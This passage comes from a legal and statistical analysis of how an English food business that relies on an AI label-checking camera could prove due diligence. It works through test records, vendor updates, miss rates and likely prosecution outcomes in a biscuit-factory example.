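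A language model may give different answers to the same question, so repeating a query once is not enough. Suppose a bakery runs the offending label through the same version 100 times. If the model passes it 97 times, a single test on a similar label would almost certainly have revealed the weakness, and the bakery will have to explain why nobody ran one. If the model passes it only three times, the defence is much stronger, because ten tests would have had only about a 26% chance of finding the problem.

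### Getting records from the vendor

Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how a person harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system" (Parallel Parliament). A business may have the same problem if its vendor refuses to provide test results or an update history.

An English criminal court can summon a person to produce documents that are likely to be material evidence. Courts do not allow a general search through somebody else's files, so a business that asks for the update notes and test results for the version running on 3 March has a better chance than one that asks for everything about the model. The summons may be of little use if the vendor is abroad. A contract that entitles the customer to these records is more dependable.

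Vendors may also object that the material is a trade secret. Testimony at a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which is drafting Rule 707, questioned whether a model's maker would have to disclose its training materials and source code. A business pleading due diligence rarely needs either, since a court could not learn how often the tool misses glass from its source code but might from a test report.

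Under the draft note to Rule 707, the judge would consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators had access to the system. A vendor that keeps its system secret could therefore weaken its customer's evidence.

If a business first reads a good test report while preparing for trial, the report may show that the tool was reliable, but not that the business checked before relying on it. A vendor's internal report of a fault it concealed would be more useful at that stage, because it could support a claim that the offence was due to the vendor's default.

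### Missing logs and replaced models

Capture, an earlier Post Office system that ran from floppy disks, shows how hard it can be to reconstruct what old software did. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised the problem, the Post Office had no information about Capture. Campaigners and former users had to piece the details together. In March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office was opposing the appeal, and the person convicted had already died.

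Gaps in the record usually count against a business that pleads due diligence, much as they did against Dealers Auto Auction in its tax case. The presumption that a log is accurate does not help if nobody kept one.

A defendant can still prove the defence without a log. Staff can describe what they did, and dated test results from before the offence can show how the tool performed at the time. But a court may not believe unsupported testimony, particularly if the witness is describing one of thousands of routine checks. It would also be more suspicious if the logs were deleted after a customer complained than if they were deleted on a routine schedule.

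If the vendor has since replaced the model, testing the new version is a poor substitute for testing the old one. The new version may catch the faulty packet because the vendor fixed the problem, or miss it because an update introduced a different problem. If the vendor has kept the old version, an expert can still test it with the original settings.

The original photograph is valuable even if the old model is gone. If the glass is plainly visible, the camera worked, and the fault must have been in the model, its settings or how its result was handled. If the glass is hidden under the biscuits, no classifier could have found it from that picture, and the factory would have to explain why it relied on a camera to look for glass.

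## Records that would support the defence, with a worked example

Section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* does not require a business to keep records of its checks, but these records are usually the best evidence that it took care. They can also help the prosecution. The refusals book in *Pinch a Pound* did the shop more harm than good because it showed that staff were not following the system.

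### Nine kinds of record

The table lists records a court might ask for from a business that relied on an AI tool. None of the rulings in it concerned AI, so every entry involves some analogy. "Decided" means a court has expected something similar from a business that relied on another kind of check. "Inference" means the support comes from other rules, research or common sense.

| Record | What it would help to prove | Closest ruling | Basis |
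|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for choosing the tool, with the vendor's test report | The tool was a sensible precaution | *Riley*, *Sudbury* | Decided for suppliers and contractors |
| Tests on site before use | The tool finds the relevant fault on this line | *Boots*, *Balding* | Decided for goods |
| Tests by somebody independent of the vendor | The vendor's figures are honest | *Taylor* | Mostly inference |
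| The name of the person responsible | Somebody had the job and the authority to stop the line | *Tesco*, *Kilhey Court* | Partly decided |
| Training | Staff knew what to do with the tool's results | *Pinch a Pound*, *Lewin* | Decided |
| Counts of items checked, rejected and confirmed as faulty | Somebody would have noticed if the tool stopped working | *Golden Wonder*, *Dealers Auto* | Decided for other machines and software |
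| Alarms and the response to each | The business acted on warnings | *Pinch a Pound*, *Gibson* | Decided for checks by staff |
| Tests after each update | The earlier results still held | None | Inference |
| A fallback for breakdowns | Nothing went out unchecked | None | Inference |

Courts have not insisted on independent testing. In *Taylor* the wholesalers' mistake was failing to have the paint analysed at all, and in *P M Supplies* the court objected to the amount of testing, not to the importer doing some of it in-house. The case for an outside tester comes mainly from the audit experiment in Gujarat. A factory that makes up its own faulty packs is already independent of the vendor, so it would gain less from hiring a laboratory than a business with only the vendor's figures would.

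No court has required a business to decide in advance who is responsible for a tool, but *Kilhey Court* gives businesses a good reason to do so.

The directors should also see the records. Under *Tesco*, a company has to prove that the people who run it took care, and a test report seen only by packing-line staff is poor evidence of that. Roy Tozer, a lawyer writing in *The Caterer*, advises food businesses to keep written evidence that directors helped to review the controls and decide how to fix problems. However, minutes showing that the board saw a high miss rate and did nothing would be strong evidence for the prosecution.

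Nottinghamshire County Council's *Due diligence business information*, a 2015 leaflet for food businesses, likewise recommends written instructions, recorded training and stated responsibilities. It also tells businesses to record customers' complaints and deal with any trends. The leaflet warns that HACCP, the standard method for planning food safety controls, does not account for risks such as labelling errors. A business that kept only its HACCP records might therefore have no evidence about its labels, even though an undeclared allergen can be fatal.

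### Factory standards on updates and breakdowns

Private food safety standards, which many supermarkets require their suppliers to meet, help fill the two gaps in the table. BRCGS, a company that publishes one of them, has rules for equipment that checks labels on a packing line, such as barcode scanners. The factory must test the equipment at the start and end of every packing run, and often enough in between that it can hold back the affected packs if the equipment fails. The factory also needs a procedure for breakdowns, such as a manual check that staff have trained for. Only trained and authorised staff may change safety-critical settings.

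A quick test at the start of a run is less informative for an AI camera than for a barcode scanner. A scanner that rejects one wrong barcode will probably reject the next, but a camera may reject one wrong label and pass another. A camera that misses 40% of wrong labels has a 60% chance of catching a single test pack. With three varied test packs at the start of the run and three at the end, its chance of catching all six is about 5%.

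The rules quoted here come from Issue 9 of the standard. BRCGS changed some of its requirements for audits from 10 August 2026, so a factory would need to check the current wording.

FSSC (2026), a foundation that runs a rival certification scheme, requires suppliers of new equipment to prove before installation that the equipment meets the factory's written specification. The factory must keep evidence of successful commissioning and assess the risks of any change to existing equipment. This clause does not mention software updates, but an update that alters which packs a camera rejects almost certainly counts as a change. According to the research organisation Campden BRI, the scheme's new rules on AI cover the use of AI in certification, so they do not settle the point. DNV's *SQF Edition 10* describes a similar duty, under a third scheme, to assess risks before modifying equipment or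 changing labels.

The most detailed rules are in *Annex 22*, a draft on AI in medicine factories from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. Under the draft, a factory writes its pass mark and test plan before testing. It tests the model on data not used to train it, and records when and how many times it has used each test set. After any change to the model, the equipment or the process, it must consider whether to retest, and fully justify a decision not to. The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A factory can prove this only if it measured its human inspectors' miss rate before the model replaced them.

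These rules are not law for a biscuit factory, and Annex 22 is not yet law even for a medicine factory. The software company Scilife reports that the European Medicines Agency aimed to deliver a final text in the last quarter of 2026. The draft would keep language models out of critical tasks, but GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reconsidering this. A food business that fell short of the draft could fairly reply that inspectors wrote it for drug manufacturing. It would find it harder to excuse ignoring a step in the standard it is certified to.

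### A camera that checks allergen labels

Suppose a factory in England bakes and packs 12 kinds of biscuit under its own name. It packs 400,000 packets a week. An AI camera photographs each packet and rejects it if the label does not declare the allergens in the recipe. One packet in 20,000 has the wrong label, or 20 a week. The camera misses 5% of these, so the factory sells an average of one wrongly labelled packet a week, or 52 a year.

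The quality manager might try to monitor this by reading the labels on 3,000 randomly chosen released packs each week. If one of roughly 400,000 packs is faulty, the chance that the sample includes it is 3,000 ÷ 400,000, or 0.75%. The manager would find a faulty pack about once every 133 weeks, and would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none in a year. Even if the camera broke down and passed all 20 faulty packs in a week, the sample would have only a 14% chance of including any of them. Fifty-two clean samples would be very weak evidence that the camera worked.

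Staff who review the packs the camera rejects can correct false alarms, but they never see the faulty pack that the camera passed. Suppose the camera wrongly rejects 0.1% of good packs, which is 400 a week. With the 19 faulty packs it catches, staff have 419 to review, which takes about three and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

The review does produce one valuable figure, the number of rejects that were really faulty, which is much more useful than the total number of rejects. If the camera stopped recognising wrong labels but kept raising false alarms, the total would fall from 419 to 400. Nobody would notice, because a weekly count of this size normally varies by about 20. But the count of confirmed faults would fall from 19 to zero, which would be obvious. A factory that recorded only the total would make the same mistake as Dealers Auto Auction, which assumed that its software worked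 because it was producing some forms.

Complaints may reveal more than the random sample. If one buyer in ten noticed the wrong label and complained, the factory would receive about five complaints a year.

The average of 20 a week could also be misleading, because most of the year's 1,040 packs might come from a single afternoon when somebody left a roll of old labels on the line. Those packs would look alike, so the camera might catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. Both BRCGS and FSSC require staff to make sure the old labels have gone before a new product starts. BRCGS also requires a factory to compare the number of labels it used with the number it expected to use. That comparison would probably reveal a thousand missing labels, though not one or two. Like the fuel measurements on the *Marathassa*, these checks do not depend on the device that may have failed.

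### Testing the camera with known faults

A challenge test measures the camera's miss rate directly. If a factory puts 59 wrongly labelled packs through the camera and it catches them all, the sampling formula used for the toys gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. A camera with a 5% miss rate would have only a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of catching all 59. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 packs without a miss. For this factory, a rate below 1% would mean selling no more than about one faulty pack every five weeks.

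The camera in the example would probably fail the smaller test, because a camera with a true miss rate of 5% would miss about three of the 59. The factory then has to decide what to do. It could improve the lighting, lower the threshold for rejecting packs or add a second check, and a court would want to see its decision.

It should not simply repeat the test until the camera passes. If the packs land differently each time, so that each attempt is a fresh trial, a camera with a 5% miss rate has about an even chance of getting at least one perfect score in 14 attempts. A file containing only that score would be misleading, which is a good reason to record every attempt, as the draft Annex 22 recommends.

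Requiring the camera to catch all 59 faults will often reject a good camera, because one that misses only 1% of faults would fail about 45% of the time. The factory could instead test more packs and allow one miss. If the camera catches 92 out of 93, the factory can again be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, but it has to choose the larger test before it starts.

A good overall result can hide a problem with one product. If the factory spreads 59 faulty packs over its 12 kinds of biscuit, it tests about five of each. Catching all five shows only that the miss rate for that biscuit is probably below 45%. Annex 22 would require enough test items in each relevant group, and 59 of each biscuit would be 708 packs. At 200 packs a minute, they would take less than four minutes to run, although preparing the wrong labels would take much longer. The factory can reuse the packs.

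How often to repeat a test depends on how quickly the equipment can go wrong. Dairy Food Safety Victoria, an Australian regulator, suggests that checking a fixed thermometer in a refrigerated tank once a year may be enough, while a pH meter usually needs calibrating at least daily. For an AI camera, running a few varied test packs each day makes sense because the lamps get dirty gradually. A software update also calls for the longer test, because it can suddenly change how the camera performs.

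### Smaller businesses and lesser dangers

A village bakery with the same camera and error rates would create much less risk. If it packed 800 packets a week, it would make a labelling mistake about every 25 weeks and sell one faulty pack in nearly ten years. Nottinghamshire County Council says it would not be reasonable for a small baker to copy a national bakery's quality system. Oxfordshire County Council says that even for Boots, the court suggested only random sampling, "whether statistically controlled or not". The bakery could put ten wrong labels through the camera after each update and write the date and results in a notebook. It would not need an outside tester, and weekly counts of confirmed faults would mostly be zero.

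A small bakery would still need to train whoever uses the camera, name the person in charge of it and act on its alarms. These steps cost little, and a faulty pack from a small bakery is as dangerous to a customer with a nut allergy as one from a large factory.

The records needed depend at least as much on the danger as on the size of the business. If the camera only checked that labels were straight, a random sample and a count of rejects would be enough. If 2% of the people who buy the factory's ordinary biscuits are allergic to the undeclared ingredient, about one of the 52 faulty packs each year would reach such a person. If the packs promised that the biscuits contained no nuts, a large share of the buyers might have a nut allergy. The council advises producers of "free from" foods to take extra care, and a court could reasonably expect the test with 299 packs and a second check on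 the line.

### What an update does to earlier tests

Now suppose the vendor updates the camera's software and announces that it will produce fewer false alarms. The share of good packs the camera rejects does fall, from 0.1% to 0.05%. But the miss rate rises from 5% to 40%, so the factory starts selling eight faulty packs a week.

By the usual measure of accuracy, the new version is better. The old one made about 401 mistakes a week (400 false alarms and one miss), so it was right about 99.90% of the time. The new one makes about 208 (200 false alarms and eight misses), so it is right about 99.95% of the time. The vendor could honestly advertise the improvement. Staff would be pleased too, because they would have 212 rejects to review instead of 419.

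The only warning in the weekly figures would be a fall in confirmed faults from 19 to 12. If faults occur independently, a count of 12 or lower would happen by chance about one week in 16, so a manager could reasonably wait for another week's figures. After three weeks the total would be about 36 instead of 57, a fall that would hardly ever happen by chance, but by then the factory would have sold about 24 faulty packs. A test with ten varied wrong labels on the first morning would have had a 99.4% chance of exposing the problem.

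The original test results still have some value after an update. The camera and lighting are the same, and if the old version did well, the factory had some reason to trust the vendor. But the results measured the old version's miss rate, and nobody can calculate the new version's miss rate from that.

Reusing the same test packs makes it easy to compare the versions. But if the factory sent the vendor photographs of the packs the camera missed, the vendor may have trained the new version on them. The camera may then catch those packs but still miss others with similar labels, so the factory should keep some test packs that the vendor never sees.

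The factory also needs to know when an update is coming. BRCGS's limits on who may change critical settings are of little use if the vendor can change the whole model remotely without warning. A contract that requires notice, lets the factory postpone an update and keeps the old version available would deal with this.

### The charge and the available defence

Three weeks after the update, a customer with a hazelnut allergy becomes seriously ill after eating biscuits from a mislabelled pack. Trading standards officers prosecute the factory under regulation 10 of *The Food Information Regulations 2014*, which makes it an offence in England to fail to declare certain allergens. The regulations apply section 21 of the Food Safety Act to this offence, so the factory can plead due diligence.

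The factory prepared the food, so it can't use the easier routes that section 21 offers to retailers and has to rely on the general defence. Tozer explains that preparing food includes manufacturing, processing or treating it. A company that only packed biscuits somebody else had baked might argue that it had not prepared them, but relying on that argument would be unwise.

As in *Naish v Gore*, the magistrates would have some freedom in judging the precautions, so the results below are only the more likely ones.

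### If the factory never tested the camera

If the factory relied on a brochure's claim that the camera was 99.9% accurate, it would very likely be convicted. The figure is true of the camera before the update, but it does not show the miss rate. The factory never asked for the miss rate and never tested the camera with a wrong label.

The factory's best argument is that testing at installation would have made no difference, because the update caused the problem later. This is unlikely to succeed, since a similar argument did not help Boots. More importantly, the factory has to prove that it took all reasonable precautions, and testing was an obvious one that it left out. It could serve a notice blaming the vendor for the update, but that would not make up for the lack of testing.

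### If it tested only before the update

Suppose instead that the factory ran all 708 test packs when it installed the camera, recorded the 35 that the camera missed, and accepted a miss rate of about 5%, which may or may not have been good enough. The vendor emailed the factory about the update, but nobody repeated the test. Each morning an operator tested the camera with a pack that had no label, and the camera rejected it.

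The factory has a respectable argument. It tested the camera thoroughly, the vendor described the update as an improvement, and no English court has held that a business must retest software after an update. It could also cite *MacMillan Bloedel* and argue that it could not have foreseen this particular fault.

A conviction still seems more likely than an acquittal. Under *Pinch a Pound*, diligence includes making sure that precautions remain adequate, and the factory knew that the vendor had changed the software its main precaution depended on. The test packs were on a shelf and would have taken minutes to run. The morning check showed that the camera was switched on, but a missing label is much easier to spot than a missing word. If the factory held an FSSC certificate, the prosecutor could add that the certification scheme required the factory to assess changes to equipment. BSI (2021)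 also lists new technology and different equipment among the reasons to review a HACCP plan and perhaps revalidate it.

The factory would have a stronger defence if the vendor had installed the update overnight without telling anyone. If the customer had bought a pack made the next morning, an acquittal would be quite possible. For a pack made three weeks later, the factory would also have to explain why nobody had investigated the fall in confirmed faults, and why it had signed a contract that allowed updates without notice.

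Either way, the vendor might itself be charged under section 20 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, which the 2014 regulations also apply, if its act or default caused the offence. An update that weakened an allergen check looks more like a default if the vendor released it without notice than if it announced the update in advance and invited customers to test it.

### If it tested after the update as well

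If the factory had tested the new version before using it, this customer would probably not have fallen ill. Suppose it does test, and the camera misses 24 of the first 59 packs. The factory records the result and each step it takes in response. The quality manager, whose job description authorises her to do so, takes the camera out of use and holds every pack made since the last successful test. Nobody can read 200 labels a minute, so staff slow the line, check each roll of labels as they load it and inspect packs at set intervals. The vendor restores the old version, and the factory runs all 708 test packs again before switching the camera back on.

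A month later, another customer falls ill after eating from a wrongly labelled pack, one of the 5% that the old version misses.

The factory can prove that it responded well to the update, but the update did not cause this offence. The prosecutor will concentrate on the 35 misses in the first test, because those records show that the factory knew it was probably selling a faulty pack every week. The *Golden Wonder* ruling would be little help, because the danger here is much greater. If the factory did nothing about the known misses, it could well be convicted, with its own test report as the main evidence.

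An acquittal becomes likely if the file also contains a sensible response to those misses. Suppose the factory improved its checks between products, which cut wrong labels from 20 a week to ten, and added a barcode scanner that catches 80% of the faulty packs the camera misses. It would then sell 10 × 5% × 20% = 0.1 faulty packs a week, or about five a year instead of 52. This assumes the scanner works as well on the labels the camera tends to miss as it does on others, which the factory would also need to test.

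The prosecutor could still suggest a third check, and with a danger this serious some magistrates might agree. But the factory could show what it had considered, what each measure achieved and why it had stopped there. That is about the best evidence a business with an imperfect tool can offer that it took all reasonable precautions, even if it did not take every conceivable one.

The same file might keep the case out of court. Food Standards Scotland suggests in its guidance that manufacturers tell their local officers how they manage allergens and ask whether the measures are adequate, because this makes the measures more likely to be accepted as due diligence. Under *Taylor*, the factory could not hand its responsibility to those officers, but it could learn about a missing check in time to add it. Officers who already knew the system would also have more to consider when deciding whether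 to prosecute.
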